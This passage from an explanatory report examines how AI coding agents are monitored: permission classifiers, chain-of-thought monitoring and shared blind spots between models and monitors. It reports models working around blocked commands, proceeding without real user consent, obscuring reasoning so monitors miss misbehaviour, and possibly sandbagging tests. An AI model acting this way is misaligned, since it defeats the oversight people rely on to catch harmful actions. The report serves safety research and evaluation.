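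Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on tasks that make this problem as severe as possible. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the acceptable risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions. One reason is that over a third of the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which it doesn't check. Among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. It blocked harmless actions slightly more often than dangerous ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about zero.

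Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's figures, because their tasks are deliberately ambiguous and ordinary work mostly isn't. They tested the April 2026 version, which Anthropic has since changed. Still, a monitor that does well on ordinary traffic can apparently be useless for judging ambiguous requests. A better model might not solve this entirely, since the right answer depends on what the user meant, which the record may not show.

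Anthropic reported in March that it had tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. By August, it had given the classifier more facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It had also added a rule that the classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, whatever the user appears to have said, so that these decisions don't depend on interpreting the user's consent. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run it personally.

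### Evidence from real use

In the flagged sessions discussed earlier, serious unrequested harm was more than twice as common with manual approval (6.3%) as with auto mode (2.4%). Anthropic had a model grade each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Manual approval did worse at every level of severity tested.

But users chose their own mode, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions in each mode and 63 in each contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag all 63 and 937 others in manual mode, 6.3% of flagged sessions contain serious harm. If they flag all 63 and 2,562 others in auto mode, the rate is 2.4%, although auto mode has prevented nothing. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode. The grading model could also have made systematic mistakes, particularly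 about what users had asked for, which the classifier also tends to get wrong.

Some of the other evidence does little to show whether auto mode prevents harm. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone could produce that figure, because at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block. Anthropic also commissioned a test in which none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through planted instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so nearly all of the protection came from the models' own resistance to hijacking.

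### Monitoring the chain of thought

Auto mode ignores the agent's reasoning by design, but other monitors read it. The chain of thought is most useful when an action could have an innocent explanation. If a model does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, its answers alone don't show whether it lacks the ability or is failing on purpose, but its reasoning may. Wiping a database looks alarming even without the reasoning. Anthropic regards monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary, because the first can catch a model that conceals its reasons and the second can catch one whose actions look harmless.

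Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on models writing down the reasoning they actually use. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported a substantial decrease in monitors' ability to detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought of Astra, the company's new flagship model.

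OpenAI had Astra do a task and a second model answer a question about it, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. This monitor read Astra's chain of thought, its actions, or both, and OpenAI compared its answers with the truth. Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when the monitor read only the chain of thought, and generally also when it read everything, but easier when the monitor read only the actions. Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some nearly empty, that left out the evidence the monitor needed. Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than monitors limited to actions.

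Astra also has much more control over how it writes its chain of thought. OpenAI tested this by giving models ordinary questions with an instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as alternating between capital and small letters throughout. In chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. A model that can control its written reasoning in this way might also be able to leave out whatever would reveal misbehavior to a monitor.

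Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, when it has to answer immediately, Astra solves half of the mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol reaches that rate only on problems that take them under four minutes. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

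A capable model can sometimes evade its monitors, as Astra did in some tests when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning on tasks hard enough to require written reasoning, which probably limits the risk for now. But that limit will weaken if later models can do harder tasks without writing out their reasoning.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because its tests suggest that Astra is better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. However, the monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, which has become less informative. To use invented figures, if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 37% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved about equally often. But other tests that don't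 rely on reasoning also favoured Astra. In one, after a second model blocked a command, Sol retried a similar command or tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did.

It isn't clear why Astra's reasoning has become less informative. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before it writes anything. OpenAI is quite confident that the design doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried more about the precedent, since other companies may take the technique further until nobody can read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

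Outsiders may have even less to read, because OpenAI normally shows them summaries of the reasoning instead of the original. The AI Security Institute found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that developers need ways to audit models besides reading the chain of thought.

### Blind spots that monitors share with the systems they check

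A monitor is most useful when it notices the monitored system's mistakes. Models from the same company presumably share much of their training, so they may make the same mistakes and fail to notice them in each other. Anthropic uses a Claude model to check Claude, and OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor in many of its tests of Astra.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures how similar two models' mistakes are, after allowing for the agreement one would expect from their accuracy alone. For questions with two possible answers, the basic calculation is:

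similarity = (actual agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. They are then both wrong on 5.5% of questions, so the second model shares 55% of the first one's errors. (The paper's full measure also takes account of the models' confidence, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.) If the second model acts as a monitor and flags every answer it disagrees with, the effect is large:

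| Similarity | Share of the first model's errors that the monitor catches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 18% |

The monitor is right 90% of the time in every row. Its accuracy is therefore a poor measure of its value unless one also knows how similar its mistakes are to those of the system it checks.

"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" compared 130 models and found that more accurate ones tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. It also had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without access to the correct answers. The graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

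These results are correlations from early 2025, and the comparison of mistakes used multiple-choice questions. Monitoring an agent is a different task, and two models with the same gaps in their knowledge of chemistry may not both fail to notice that an agent is about to delete the wrong files. But if the trend also holds for monitoring, developers will lose some of the benefit of a second model as people become less able to check the first.

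*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had models judge how risky or how correct actions were in four sets of coding and tool-use tasks. Models more often failed to report a bad action when it appeared as something they had just done than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Telling a model that the action was its own did not by itself have this effect.

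Developers can therefore reduce this bias by having the monitor read the action in a separate conversation, even if the same model produced the action. But Khullar and colleagues point out that developers often test monitors on a fixed set of examples that the monitor did not produce. A model that checks its own work could pass such a test and then do worse in deployment.

Using another developer's model as the monitor might reduce shared errors, though the study of 130 models suggests it won't eliminate them. Safeguards that involve no judgement are probably more independent. A server that blocks deletion of a protected database doesn't need to detect bad commands, so it can't share a model's failure to detect them.

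### Who checks the monitor

An organisation could have a second monitor check the first, but the two monitors could also share errors, and someone would have to check the second monitor too. The chain has to end with people or with tests whose answers people already know. Someone also needs to check that the monitor is switched on, since OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

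At least three jobs remain for people, and they require different abilities:

| Job | Example | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | Listing the servers to which an agent may send data | Knowledge of the organisation's systems and of which losses would be permanent |
| Judging escalated cases | Deciding whether an agent may continue after three blocks in a row | The skill to understand the action, knowledge of the task, and the time and authority to stop it |
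| Testing the monitor | Planting harmful actions and counting how many it blocks | Knowledge of how agents fail, and enough statistics to interpret the results |

Auto mode comes with more than 20 rules about what to block, and initially trusts only the code repository the user is working in. Organisations can add their own servers and exceptions. A mistake in the rules affects every session, so the person who writes them needs to know more than someone who approves a single command. Who can change the rules also matters. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if a project's settings file is set to bypass permissions, the session goes into manual mode instead, so a project's author can't remove the checks on other people's agents.

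Escalated cases should be rare. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach the limit of 20 blocks. An agent that reaches it much sooner has probably kept trying something it shouldn't, or is working on a task whose harmless actions the classifier wrongly blocks. A person then has to work out which happened, perhaps after hours without looking at the agent's work. Bainbridge described the same problem for plant operators who take over only when something has gone wrong.

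Sometimes nobody is there to take over. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, the AI Security Institute found that Astra often asked the user for permission before certain actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (OpenAI gives the figures as 81% and 27%). If no user is present, auto mode ends a session that reaches the limit.

Testing the monitor may be the easiest job to neglect, because a monitor that misses everything raises no alarms. OpenAI's monitor has a top severity level for actions that are part of a wider harmful plan, and has assigned it only to false alarms and synthetic test cases. Without the synthetic cases, OpenAI would have had no evidence that the monitor could recognise such a plan.

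Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, plant synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions to test a classifier meant to catch them. Apollo shared some of the attacks that got through, and Anthropic improved the classifier. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

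The unseen set was essential because Anthropic could have improved the score on the first set by fixing only those attacks. The 2% also matters because a change that fixes one blind spot can create another, so testers should repeat old tests after each change. Such tests take far less human time than tests of people, but someone still has to invent realistic faults. The classifier's weakness suggests that many of these should involve doubtful consent rather than obvious danger.

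### Whether people should stop approving routine actions

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans, so new users no longer approve each command unless they choose to. The best argument for this change is that people are poor at reviewing commands. The testers in Anthropic's experiment let most dangerous commands through, while the classifier blocked most of them. Many users had also stopped reading the prompts or had switched them off, so for them the realistic alternative to a monitor is no check at all. Removing the prompts also lets agents work longer without interruption. Anthropic says customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, although the most productive teams may have been the first to adopt it.

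The best argument against auto mode is that its classifier mostly fails when it has to infer what the user agreed to, which the user already knows. A prompt such as "This will overwrite your colleagues' work. Is that what you meant?" could settle in seconds what the classifier may be unable to determine from the record. Anthropic itself says that auto mode is "arguably" a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

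How much a person adds to the monitor depends on how well they read the commands it allows. Suppose the monitor misses 17% of dangerous actions. If a person catches half of those, the combined miss rate falls to 8.5%. If they catch only 5% of them, which is about what the testers managed on the commands that the classifier allowed, it falls to about 16%. It is hard to justify asking someone to approve hundreds of routine commands for such a small improvement, especially if this teaches them to approve without reading.

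Comparing miss rates also leaves out some risks. When one monitor checks the work of many users, a single blind spot can affect all of them at once. People who no longer approve actions may lose track of what their agents are doing, or never learn to judge it, and then do worse on the cases the monitor escalates. Anthropic also makes both the agent and the monitor, and it earns more when customers use the agent more. Independent tests like the one by Ji and colleagues are therefore valuable even when they use atypical tasks.

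Removing routine approval seems reasonable where people can undo a mistake and someone tests the monitor regularly. The case for keeping human approval is much stronger for a small set of actions that an organisation chooses in advance because they are irreversible, such as deleting backups or publishing private data. Yan's experiment suggested that showing people fewer prompts won't by itself make them read more carefully, so the remaining prompts should state what the action will affect and go to someone who knows whether that was intended.
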